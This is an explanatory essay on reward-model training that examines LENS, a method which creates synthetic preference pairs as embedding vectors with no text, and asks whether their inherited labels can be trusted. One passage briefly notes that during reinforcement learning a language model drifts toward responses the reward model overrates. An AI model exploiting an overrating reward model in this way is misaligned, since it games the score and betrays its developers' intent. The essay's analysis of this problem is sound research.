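# Can a reward model be trusted when its training preferences never existed as text?

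## Reward models, embeddings and invented training pairs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, trained so that the responses people prefer score higher. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because nobody knows how to write qualities like helpfulness and safety as a formula, and paying people to grade every response in a training run would cost far too much. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade the rest. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

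The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection. A language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. The language model does not change. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the language model on the top-scoring responses. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the language model responds to prompts over many rounds, with the score as its reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

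In all of these, the highest-scoring candidate wins, even if the reward model overrates it. A reward model can be right about most pairs and still choose badly from a large batch. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of reward models that score image captions, found that higher accuracy on preference pairs does not necessarily improve best-of-N selection.

### From preference pairs to scores

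The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response only has to be judged better than the other, so it may still be bad or even incorrect.

To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *p*, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B at *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). If the strength is *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, this becomes

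P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

so the difference between the two scores is the log-odds that A wins. The Bradley–Terry loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the response the label marks as preferred.

Suppose a person compares two summaries of a news article, A and B, and prefers A. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which implies a probability of 0.82 that A wins and gives a loss of 0.20. Had the person preferred B, the same scores would imply a probability of 0.18 for that preference and a loss of 1.70. Two equal scores always give a loss of 0.69, whichever summary the person prefers. Adding 100 to both scores would change none of these probabilities or losses, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

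The size of the correction also depends on the label. Each training step pushes the score of the preferred option up relative to the other, with a strength equal to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite outcome. In the example, that strength is 0.18 if A is labelled as preferred and 0.82 if B is, so a label that contradicts the current scores has about four and a half times the effect of one that confirms them. A developer wants this larger correction when the label is right, but it is a problem when the label is wrong. The formula contains only the two scores and their labelled order, with no term for who made the judgement, how sure they were, or whether there was a judgement at all.

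### Why labels run short

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at around one dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A relatively small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. The data typically arrive over six weeks, and a good part of the early batches is lost to quality problems. Labels work best when they compare responses from the family of models being trained, because each family has its own phrasing and makes its own mistakes, so a new model needs new labels. Teams outside the large companies often skip human data altogether. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

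*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes one response to this shortage, data augmentation, which creates additional examples from existing labelled data. Many of its cases come from robotics and simulated control, where a person compares two recordings of behaviour. If the person prefers one recording, researchers cut shorter clips from both and assume that the preference carries over to the clips, so one labelled comparison yields many. One group also tried rescaling the recorded states and adding random noise to them. They found that cutting clips was the most effective method and that the noise sometimes made results worse.

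Every such method assumes that the label still holds after the change. If the changed item is a clip, anyone who doubts this can check by watching it.

Developers can enlarge a set of preference pairs for language models in three broad ways, which differ in who, if anyone, judges the new pairs. The first is to generate new responses and pay people to compare them, which brings back the original expense. The second, now very common, is to generate new responses and have another language model compare them, which Lambert estimates costs less than one cent a pair. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased. Model judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

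The remaining way creates preference pairs without generating text. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents a method called LENS, which takes the vectors a language model computes for a real preference pair (the parent pair), makes new vectors close to them (the synthetic pair), and gives the synthetic pair the parent pair's label. No human or machine judges the synthetic pair.

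Other preference pairs have also been labelled by how they were made, without a judge. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the preferred response from a language model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, expecting the larger model to write better. Those pairs are text, so someone who suspects that the small model sometimes wrote the better answer can read a hundred pairs and count how often it did. A LENS pair can't be checked by reading because it consists of two lists of 4,096 numbers.

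### Vectors as training data

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. In the models discussed here, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt and response. From here on, "embedding" means the last token's vector at the final layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the LENS experiments, the embedding has 4,096 entries. Few of them correspond to anything a person could name, and information about the response is held in the pattern across many entries.

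The usual way to build a reward model is to attach a small "head" to a language model that turns this vector into a score. In the simplest case, the head multiplies each entry in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training then adjusts the head and, usually, the language model too.

A developer can also freeze the language model and train only the head. The developer runs every response through the language model once, stores the embeddings, and never needs the text again. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues for this approach because the language model has already learned general-purpose representations from an enormous amount of text, whereas the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data. Scarce labels should therefore go towards training the head.

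In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters on stored embeddings. Training on 10,000 examples and evaluating on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary CPU. Fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter language model for the same job took 79 minutes on a GPU, even with an efficient method that updates only a small set of added weights.

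The comparison on quality is closer. The small networks beat reward models built on GPT-2, a small, old language model, in every setting. They matched or beat the two-billion-parameter reward model when labels were few or often wrong, and matched it throughout on a harmlessness dataset. On a helpfulness dataset they fell behind, and the larger model gained more from each improvement in the labels. All the labels came from a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judges, so the results measure how well each design reproduces that model's preferences. Still, a head on frozen embeddings looks like a reasonable choice when labels are few and there is no money for more, which is also when someone would want to invent data.

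Two papers from 2026 use this approach. *IntelliAsk* adds heads to a frozen model with 20 billion parameters and trains them on human annotations to score research questions. *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, fits five linear heads, one each for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and averages their outputs into a single score. Its larger version reaches 68% mean accuracy over four benchmarks. Before freezing the language model, however, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs, so preferences had already shaped the embeddings used by the five heads. LENS starts from an ordinary chat model and has no such stage.

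Freezing the language model makes it possible to train the head on vectors without text. The Bradley–Terry loss takes two scores, and the head computes each one from a vector. It can score any list of 4,096 numbers, whether or not any text would produce that list. This would not work if the language model were still being trained, because an invented vector gives the lower layers nothing to process. Each update would also shift the embeddings of real responses, so the invented vectors would no longer match them.

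### How a variational autoencoder makes new vectors

The crudest way to invent an embedding is to add random noise to all 4,096 entries of a real one. But real responses probably do not vary equally in all 4,096 directions, and most random nudges will move a vector in ways that no change of wording would. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a design Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, learns from examples which variations are typical. It consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, and each training step runs as follows.

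1. The encoder takes an embedding and outputs two short lists, a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each entry of the latent code. The latent code in LENS has 16 entries.
2. A random draw from the bell curves with those means and spreads gives the code itself.
3. The decoder takes the 16 numbers and outputs a full-length vector.
4. A reconstruction loss measures how far that vector lies from the original embedding.
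5. A second loss pulls the bell curves towards a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and spread 1.

For each entry of the code, the second loss equals ½(*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²), which is zero when the mean *μ* is 0 and the spread *σ* is 1. Moving the mean to 2 raises the loss to 2.0, and shrinking the spread to 0.1 with the mean still at 0 raises it to about 1.8.

This second loss makes the VAE useful for inventing new vectors. With the reconstruction loss alone, training would shrink every spread to almost nothing and could scatter the codes anywhere. The decoder would learn what to output only at those exact points, and a code from the gap between two of them might decode to anything. The pull towards the Gaussian crowds the codes together and keeps each one blurred, so neighbouring codes overlap and the decoder has to output something sensible across a whole region. It also makes reconstruction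 less accurate. Sixteen blurred numbers cannot hold everything in 4,096 exact ones, so the rebuilt vector differs from the original even before anyone adds noise. A weight on the second loss, usually written *β*, sets the balance between the two losses.

A trained VAE can easily produce a new vector by encoding the embedding of a real response, adding a little noise to the code, and decoding the result. Doing this for both responses in a parent pair gives a synthetic pair. The reconstruction loss compares the decoder's output with the embeddings of real responses individually. Neither of the VAE's training losses tests whether a new vector is the embedding of any possible text, or whether a person shown that text would agree with the label.

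We can now state the title's question more exactly. A developer has a small set of real preference pairs with human labels and a larger set of synthetic pairs that carry the labels of their parent pairs. The developer trains one head on both sets and another on the real pairs alone. Both heads then score real responses to prompts that were in neither set. Does the first head rank those responses closer to how the people concerned would rank them on reflection? What evidence could show that it does, when nobody can read most of its training data?

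## How a preference pair is made without writing any text

LENS takes about twelve minutes on a single GPU to turn 1,000 human judgements into about 8,000 training pairs. Suppose that in one of those judgements, a person read two summaries of a Reddit post and preferred summary A to summary B.

### From a parent pair to a synthetic pair

The frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the post followed by A, then the post followed by B. Tao and colleagues keep one embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, from each pass. The rest of the method uses only these two embeddings.

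The VAE that compresses the embeddings is tiny, with half a million weights. Its encoder reduces each embedding from 4,096 numbers to 64 and then to a 16-number latent code, and its decoder expands the code to 64 numbers and then back to 4,096. Nearly all the weights are in the two layers that connect 4,096 numbers with 64.

Preferred and rejected embeddings pass through the same network except at one point. The encoder has two final layers, one for preferred responses and one for rejected ones, which compute the means and spreads of the code. The same summary would therefore get one code as a winner and a different code as a loser. (Scores dropped sharply when Tao and colleagues made the two kinds share every layer.)

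Training the VAE also involves a loss that an ordinary VAE does not have. This divergence term lowers the total loss when the code of the preferred response lies far from the code of the rejected one. It measures the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which for two bell-shaped clouds of this kind equals

√(‖*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻‖² + ‖*σ*⁺ − *σ*⁻‖²)

where + marks the preferred response and − the rejected one. The loss for one pair is the reconstruction loss of both embeddings, plus *β* times the pull of both codes towards the standard Gaussian, minus *γ* times this distance. Tao and colleagues set *γ* to 0.1.

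A simplified case shows how far the divergence term pushes the two codes apart. Ignoring reconstruction, suppose the codes differ in only one entry, with means +*m* and −*m* and equal spreads. With *β* at 1, the pull towards the Gaussian adds ½*m*² to the loss for each code, or *m*² in total, and the divergence term subtracts 2*γm*. The result, *m*² − 2*γm*, is lowest when *m* equals *γ*, which puts the means 2*γ* apart. At *γ* = 0.1 the separation would be 0.2, which is modest if codes in general have a spread of about 1. At *γ* = 1 it would be 2, enough for one straight cut to separate most winners from most losers. In the experiments, scores rose as *γ* went from 0 to 0.1 and fell again at 0.5 and 1. Tao and colleagues suspect that when the two groups are widely separated, the pairs are so easy to tell apart that the reward model learns little from them.

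Once the VAE is ready, LENS makes several copies of A's code and of B's, and adds fresh Gaussian noise to all 16 entries of each copy. The description of the experiments gives the noise a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), but a later appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.01. The example command in the code release, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline*, also uses a standard deviation of 0.01, though several of its other settings differ from the paper's. Anyone repeating the work would therefore have to try both values. Noise in 16 entries typically moves a code by four standard deviations, so the copies lie about 0.4 from the original code if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 0.04 if it is 0.01.

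LENS then keeps the copies to which the VAE's bell curves assign the highest probability. Copies near the mean score highest, so the filter tends to keep those that moved least. This is the procedure's only quality check, and it applies to the 16-number code. The decoder turns each remaining code into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which LENS adds to the training set without checking it.

A new pair can combine the real A with a synthetic B, a synthetic A with the real B, or a synthetic A with a synthetic B, and the A side is always marked as preferred. One synthetic copy of each summary therefore gives three new pairs, and three copies of each give fifteen.

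Taken literally, the paper's formula pairs every preferred vector in the dataset with every rejected one, whatever the prompt. That would produce millions of pairs, including some that match the preferred summary of one post with the rejected summary of another. Nobody compared those summaries, and the preferred one could easily be the worse of the two, since it was only judged better than the other summary of its own post. Tao and colleagues seem to have done something narrower, since they report augmentation factors of 2, 4 and 8, and their theorem about labels concerns pairs whose two members come from the same parent pair.

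The last step is to train the reward model, a head with 4,096 inputs, 256 hidden units and one output. It trains on the real and synthetic pairs together, all weighted equally, with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for at most 20 passes through the data. When the synthetic pairs bring the dataset to 8 times its original size, about seven in every eight pairs contain at least one vector that no text produced.

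### The experiment

The parent pairs came from two public datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, people talked with an AI assistant and chose between two replies. Some picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the rejected one in the dataset. In TL;DR, people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset and treated them as the only pairs available.

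They then tested the reward models by best-of-16 and scored each pick with Skywork, a gold reward model. Each figure below is an average Skywork score. The scale has no natural unit, but as a rough guide, a one-point lead corresponds under the Bradley–Terry formula to a 73% chance that Skywork would prefer the higher-scoring response.

| Training data and reward model | HH-RLHF, no augmentation | HH-RLHF, 4× | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, no augmentation | TL;DR, 4× | TL;DR, 8× |
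|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text, whole language model fine-tuned | 1.49 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| New text, head on frozen embeddings | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian sampling of embeddings | 1.43 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.44 | 1.48 |

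On HH-RLHF, LENS at 8× raised the head's score from 1.43 to 2.20. More than half of that gain came with the first doubling of the data, which raised the score to 1.86. The best text method reached 1.93 at 8×, after fine-tuning all eight billion weights of the language model. The LENS figure at 8× averages three runs with a reported spread of 0.12, so its lead of 0.27 over the best text method looks real but not enormous. (The paper's prose gives 1.96 and 2.17 where its table has 1.94 and 2.20, and the ablations below use 1.96. These differences are too small to matter here.)

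A cleaner comparison keeps the head the same and changes only the added data. The head scored 1.73 with text pairs and 2.20 with LENS pairs. It is surprising that LENS did better, because the text pairs had a large advantage. Tao and colleagues labelled them with a reward model they had trained on the complete datasets, each with more than 100,000 pairs, so the text baseline indirectly used about a hundred times as many human judgements as LENS did.

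One possible explanation is that small variations on trusted judgements are very good training material. Another is that the text pairs were poor. Tao and colleagues built them from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, which probably made many comparisons too obvious to be useful. They also tried three methods in which the language model labels its own responses, by acting as a judge, reusing its own reward scores or comparing how likely it was to write each response. None scored above 1.77 on HH-RLHF, and the likelihood method ended below its starting point on both datasets.

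The best evidence that the VAE matters is how poorly the two cruder methods of generating vectors performed. Adding noise directly to the 4,096 entries of an embedding made little consistent difference. Gaussian sampling, which assumes that embeddings follow a single bell curve and draws new ones from it, made the reward model steadily worse, down to 0.94 at 8× on HH-RLHF and 0.43 on TL;DR. So training a head on more vectors does not necessarily improve it, and bad vectors can undo what it learns from the real pairs.

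LENS also outperformed text augmentation with other language models. Tao and colleagues repeated the 4× test with six models from four families, ranging from 2 to 14 billion parameters. With each model, LENS added 1.7 to 2.2 times as many points as text augmentation. Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest, gained the most, going from 1.27 to 2.05.

Synthetic pairs do not replace real ones, which improved the score far more when the dataset was small. With only 100 parent pairs from HH-RLHF, 4× augmentation raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, while the head trained on 1,000 real pairs without augmentation scored 1.43. LENS also improved results with a larger set, and Tao and colleagues report that it still helped when they started from 50,000 pairs.

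One result did not depend on Skywork alone. Tao and colleagues generated 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out HH-RLHF prompts and had two reward models, one trained with LENS pairs and the other with synthetic text pairs, each choose the best response. They fine-tuned a copy of the language model on each set of choices and asked GPT-4 to compare the two copies' answers. GPT-4 preferred the copy trained on the LENS choices, by 61% to 39%, but no person judged the answers. The Skywork scores printed beside this result, 1.96 and 1.62, match the 4× scores of LENS and of the text-trained head, so those were probably the two reward models used. The comparison therefore shows an advantage over one kind of text augmentation, but it doesn't show how a model fine-tuned on the unaugmented head's choices would have done.

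LENS is also faster than generating text. Making the 8× data for HH-RLHF took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 hours with text. With training included, the whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. The VAE that generates the new pairs is 16,000 times smaller than the language model that wrote the text pairs, but the eight-billion-parameter model still has to compute the embeddings of the parent pairs and of every response that the finished reward model scores.

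### What happens when the settings change

The amount of noise makes a large difference. At 4× on HH-RLHF, a noise variance of 0.01 gave the best score, 1.96, compared with 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1. According to Tao and colleagues, too little noise produces synthetic pairs that add no variety, while too much produces pairs that no longer resemble the originals closely enough to keep their labels.

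At the low end of that range, a variance of 0.001, a copy moves only about 0.13 from its original code, so the synthetic pairs are hardly more than the VAE's reconstructions of the real ones. Yet they produced nearly 40% of the full gain, so some of the benefit must come from the compression or the pairing rather than from new variation. At the high end, a variance of 1, the noise is about as large as a typical code, and a copy should retain little of the summary it came from. If labels depended on closeness to the parent, such pairs might be expected to do harm, but the score was still slightly above the 1.43 of the unaugmented head. The gap of 0.08 is small enough to be chance, since the reported spread at this scale is 0.06, and the filter for likely codes would have pulled the worst copies back. Even so, the result does not fit well with the explanation that labels depend on closeness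 to the parent.

A poor choice of the weight *β*, which sets how strongly training pulls the codes towards the standard Gaussian, can make augmentation harmful. Scores stayed between 1.88 and 1.96 for *β* from 0.5 to 2. At 0.1 the score was 1.48, hardly better than with no augmentation, and at 5 it was 1.23, clearly worse than with none. A developer who trains the VAE badly may therefore end up with a worse reward model than they would have had without LENS, and inspecting the synthetic data would not reveal the mistake.

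Tao and colleagues also tried training the head without the real pairs. Training on real and synthetic pairs together worked better than training on either kind alone.

The headline results use the best settings on these curves, and both are measured by the same Skywork score. The reported tuning for the text baseline covers one setting, the randomness of generation, at three values (with scores of 1.63, 1.72 and 1.78). LENS was tuned more, which may explain some of its lead. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the lead appears in two datasets and six language models.

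### Methods that leave something to read

Tao and colleagues give three examples, all Reddit posts from TL;DR. Each post has two summaries, one that the LENS-trained reward model picked from 16 candidates and one that the unaugmented reward model picked. For a shy teenager's question about asking a girl to a film, Skywork scores the LENS pick 3.4 and the other −0.3, and most readers would also prefer the LENS pick. For a post about housing rules in Portland, both picks are bad. Skywork scores the LENS pick higher, at −0.8 against −2.3, but that summary ends in stray punctuation and the words "Stuff to do."

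These are examples of what the reward model chose after training. The paper includes no synthetic pairs, and probably couldn't, because deeplearning-wisc's code saves them as a file of numbers.

Other ways of stretching scarce preference data do produce new text. The nearest equivalent to adding noise is paraphrasing, which *MARS* (Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon, 2026) combines with a rule for deciding which pairs to paraphrase. Before each round of training, the current reward model scores both responses in every pair, and the difference between the scores is the margin Δ. Each pair's share of the paraphrasing budget is proportional to *e*^(−*τ*|Δ|), where *τ* sets how strongly the rule favours pairs with similar scores. With *τ* at 1 and a budget of 100 paraphrases, three pairs with margins of 0, 1 and 3 would get about 70, 26 and 4. A small language model rewords the preferred and rejected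 responses, and the new versions keep the old label.

The rule is based on the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss, which is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner. This product is 0.25 for a pair with equal scores and about 0.045 for a pair with a margin of 3, so pairs with close scores constrain the reward model's weights much more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training small chat models against the resulting reward models and having another language model judge the answers. Compared with spreading the same paraphrases evenly, MARS won between 51% and 58% of comparisons over three datasets and two chat models, mostly slim margins. It also won between 52% and 62% of comparisons with West-of-N, a method that labels the best- and worst-scoring of N generated responses.

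West-of-N resembles the way Tao and colleagues made their text pairs, which supports the suspicion that LENS was compared with a weak form of text augmentation. LENS's guarantee that a synthetic pair deserves its parent's label is strongest when the parent pair has a wide margin. But if Bhattacharjee and colleagues are right in MARS, the pairs most worth multiplying have narrow margins, where a small change is most likely to reverse the preference. With paraphrases, a sceptic can read fifty rewordings of close calls and check how often the better answer is still better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that their rule would also work with altered representations, but the pairs that nobody can read would then be concentrated where the labels are most doubtful.

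Changing a language model's internal vectors can also produce text. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it writes. It first runs 1,024 instructions through the model twice, for example once with a system prompt that calls for honesty and once with a prompt that calls for the opposite. The differences between the resulting states at each layer give a direction for honesty. *ICON²* finds directions for harmlessness, helpfulness and general quality in the same way. The model then answers each new instruction twice. For the preferred answer, *ICON²* adds 0.1 times the relevant direction in layers 10 to 20 at every token, and for the rejected answer it subtracts 0.05 times that direction.

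Like the label on a LENS pair, the label on an ICON² pair rests on an assumption, in this case that pushing towards honesty makes an answer better. But ICON² intervenes before the model writes the answer, so the text reflects the intervention. LENS alters a vector computed after the last word, so its change never appears in the text.

Chen and colleagues used their pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Llama3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers to everyday instructions, rose from 5.6% to 23.2%. Sampling five answers and ranking them with a reward model instead raised it to 16.5%. Part of that difference came from better instructions, as steering was ahead by only one to three points when both methods used the same ones.

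The speed of LENS saves little money on a project of this size. ICON² needed 72 GPU-hours and $149 to make preference data from 100,000 instructions, about a seventh of a cent per readable pair. At the same rate of roughly $2 an hour, the 4.8 hours that LENS saved on HH-RLHF are worth about $10, while the 1,000 human judgements would cost at least $1,000 at Lambert's prices. Such a small saving is a poor reason to give up readable data, so the argument for LENS has to rest on its higher scores. The saving would matter more to someone who wanted millions of pairs or had to make new ones every day.

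Unlike LENS, a more recent method records both the text and the reason for each preference. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written standard and generates situations and responses to fit it. One model judge scores how well a response meets the standard, and another, which does not see the standard, scores its overall quality. The method keeps only the situations in which meeting the standard also improves the second judge's score. DPO on 20,000 of these pairs beat DPO on 35,000 human-annotated pairs on four benchmarks. Synthetic data can evidently compete with human data and still be inspected, though the quality of these pairs depends on two model judges.

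Researchers have also continued to work on vectors, mostly for purposes other than making new pairs. The method closest to LENS comes from speech synthesis. *RRPO* (2025) trains a reward model for emotional speech on embeddings of real recordings, each shifted a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the loss. Each shifted embedding keeps its original label. Like LENS, *RRPO* assumes that a small shift leaves the label correct, but LENS chooses the shift at random. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly shifts the vectors that represent individual input tokens, and compares this with training on paraphrases and on altered text.

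Two other methods use tools like those in LENS on real responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits an embedding into a code of 128 numbers that determines the reward and a code of 512 that should not affect it, and trains a decoder to rebuild the embedding from both. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) uses auxiliary networks to compare a language model's internal states on real preference pairs with those of a reference model, to keep the two sets of states from becoming too different during training.

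### The case for trust

Someone who wants to rely on a reward model trained with LENS needs an argument with roughly these premises:

1. A synthetic pair deserves the label of its parent pair.
2. Synthetic vectors lie where the embeddings of real responses lie.
3. Adding synthetic pairs lowers the reward model's error on real responses.
4. Where people cannot read the training pairs, other checks would reveal serious faults in them.

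The claim about lower error has the most direct support, because the best-of-16 tests used real text. It might be true even if the labels were often wrong and the vectors resembled no possible response, because training on disturbed inputs, even unrealistic ones, can make a model less sensitive to chance patterns in a small dataset. A developer who only wanted to pick summaries of Reddit posts could decide that the scores were good enough without knowing why the method worked.

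That attitude becomes risky when the reward model has to judge responses unlike those in the test. During reinforcement learning, the language model keeps shifting towards responses that the reward model overrates. A developer needs an explanation of the gain to expect it to survive this shift. Tao and colleagues attribute it to the synthetic pairs being plausible responses with correct labels, so their explanation depends on the claims about labels and location. The failure of Gaussian sampling fits this explanation, but the small gain that remained at the highest noise level fits it less well.

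Nobody can test the claims about labels and location by reading a sample, so they need another test, one that doesn't miss the same errors as the system it checks. Tao and colleagues did check the labels of their synthetic pairs, but they used another reward head, trained on 100,000 real pairs from the same dataset and scoring the same kind of embedding.

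## What the label on a synthetic pair means, and how often it is wrong

When a person reads two summaries and picks A, the label on that pair records what the person chose, even if the choice was careless. Nobody made such a choice for a synthetic pair. Its label could still be a prediction that someone who read the texts behind the two vectors would prefer the text whose vector is marked as preferred. Or it could mean that a reward model gives one vector a higher score than the other.

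Developers want the label to predict what people prefer, because the finished reward head will stand in for human judgment. To test that prediction, they would need two texts for people to compare, and synthetic vectors have no text. Anyone can check how a reward model ranks the pair without text, by feeding it both vectors and comparing the scores. Tao and colleagues support their labels with a theorem and a measurement, both about reward model scores. Neither shows what a person would prefer.

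### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the LENS paper is about an ideal reward head, written here as *R*. *R* has the lowest Bradley–Terry loss of any head of the chosen design, measured over the whole population of preference pairs that the dataset was drawn from. Nobody has this head, and even it would reproduce any mistake that most labellers share.

The proof rests mainly on three assumptions:

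- *R* is smooth. Moving its input a distance *x* changes the score by at most *L* times *x*^*α*, where *α* is at most 1.
- The decoder is smooth. Two codes a distance *x* apart decode to vectors at most *K* times *x* apart.
- The VAE never rebuilds a real embedding with an error larger than *ε*.

From there the proof follows the noise through the procedure. Except in rare cases, the noise moves a code by no more than some distance *t*. The decoder turns this into a movement of at most *Kt* among the 4,096-number vectors, and the reconstruction error adds at most *ε*. Each synthetic vector therefore lies within *Kt* + *ε* of its parent, so its score under *R* differs from the parent's by at most *L*(*Kt* + *ε*)^*α*. In the worst case the preferred vector loses that much and the rejected one gains it, which gives

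*R*(*s*⁺) − *R*(*s*⁻) ≥ *R*(*e*⁺) − *R*(*e*⁻) − 2*L*(*Kt* + *ε*)^*α*

where *e* marks the real embeddings and *s* the synthetic ones. If the parent pair's margin is larger than the penalty at the end, the synthetic pair keeps the parent's order.

The distance *t* depends on the standard deviation of the noise *σ*, the length of the code *d* and the accepted risk *δ* of a larger movement:

*t* = *σ*√(*d* + 2√(*d* ln(4/*δ*)) + 2 ln(4/*δ*))

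With 16 entries and 95% confidence, ln(4/*δ*) is 4.38 and the sum under the outer root is about 41.5, so *t* is about 6.4 times *σ*. This is either 0.64 or 0.064, depending on which of the paper's two noise settings is correct.

The other quantities in the penalty have no known values. Tao and colleagues do not report *L*, *K* or *α*. They give 0.83 for *ε*, but this is an average squared error on held-out embeddings, and the theorem requires the largest distance, which an average does not bound. It is also unclear what was averaged. By the paper's formula, 0.83 is the average squared length of the whole error, so a typical distance would be about 0.9. But they also call it a mean squared error, which software usually averages over the entries of each embedding, and then a typical distance would be about 58.

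Even with the more favorable figure, the guarantee could be very useful or useless. Suppose that *K* and *α* are both 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty is then about 3.1 times *L*. If *L* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.31, and most pairs with a clear margin keep their order. If *L* is 1, the penalty is 3.1, which exceeds the average margin that Tao and colleagues measured on real pairs. They describe the conditions for a useful bound as easy to satisfy, but without the missing constants we can't tell whether the noise and reconstruction error are small enough.

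The proof limits how far *R*'s scores can move in either direction, so it applies to wrong orderings as well as correct ones. If *R* strongly favours the response that a labeller rejected, it will also favour that response in the synthetic copies, and their labels will be as wrong as the parent's. The argument does not depend on *R* measuring preferences. Applied to a smooth function that estimates the length of a response, it would show that the longer response stays longer.

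### A judge from the same family

Tao and colleagues partly fill this gap by using a head trained on 100,000 real pairs as a substitute for *R* and scoring both the parent pairs and the synthetic ones with it. The synthetic pairs kept 93.9% of the original orderings. The average score difference between preferred and rejected fell from 2.86 to 2.64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this lowers the probability of the labelled order from 95% to 93%.

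The judge would have reversed far more than one pair in sixteen if the VAE had scrambled the vectors, so this result rules out that failure. But if the people who labelled HH-RLHF tended to reward a confident tone over a correct answer, the judge would have learned the same preference from its own HH-RLHF labels and would agree with labels that reflect it. It had probably also trained on many of the parent pairs and their labels, since those came from the training data too. The average gap of 2.86 is consistent with this, because it indicates very high confidence in judgements on which people often disagree.

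Repeating the check with a head trained on shuffled labels would provide a control and take little compute. That head's scores would contain no information about preferences, but they would still put every pair in some order. If synthetic pairs also kept about 94% of those orderings, the check would have measured little more than the smoothness of reward heads.

The same problem arises with much stronger judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 criteria for grading medical answers. All three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the majority verdict on 97%. The paper notes that the 97% is not independent evidence of correctness, because Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three voters.

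Judges made in different ways can disagree badly. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) measured the margins of preference pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset with an ordinary reward model and with an implicit reward. The implicit reward is a score based on how much preference training changed the probability that a small language model gives to a response. The two sets of margins were only weakly related, and pairs with a large positive margin on one measure sometimes had a strongly negative margin on the other. Yet implicit rewards from a one-billion-parameter model and a three-billion-parameter model agreed closely. The LENS check resembles this second comparison, where high agreement is easy to get.

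### How often the parent's label is wrong

A synthetic pair's label can be no more accurate than its parent's, except by luck, so the quality of the human labels matters. Their true error rate can't be measured directly. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that no ground truth exists for whether a preference is correct, so it judges each method by the models trained on the cleaned data. Researchers can measure how often people agree, but according to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of major RLHF papers found no agreement statistics in most of their methodology sections.

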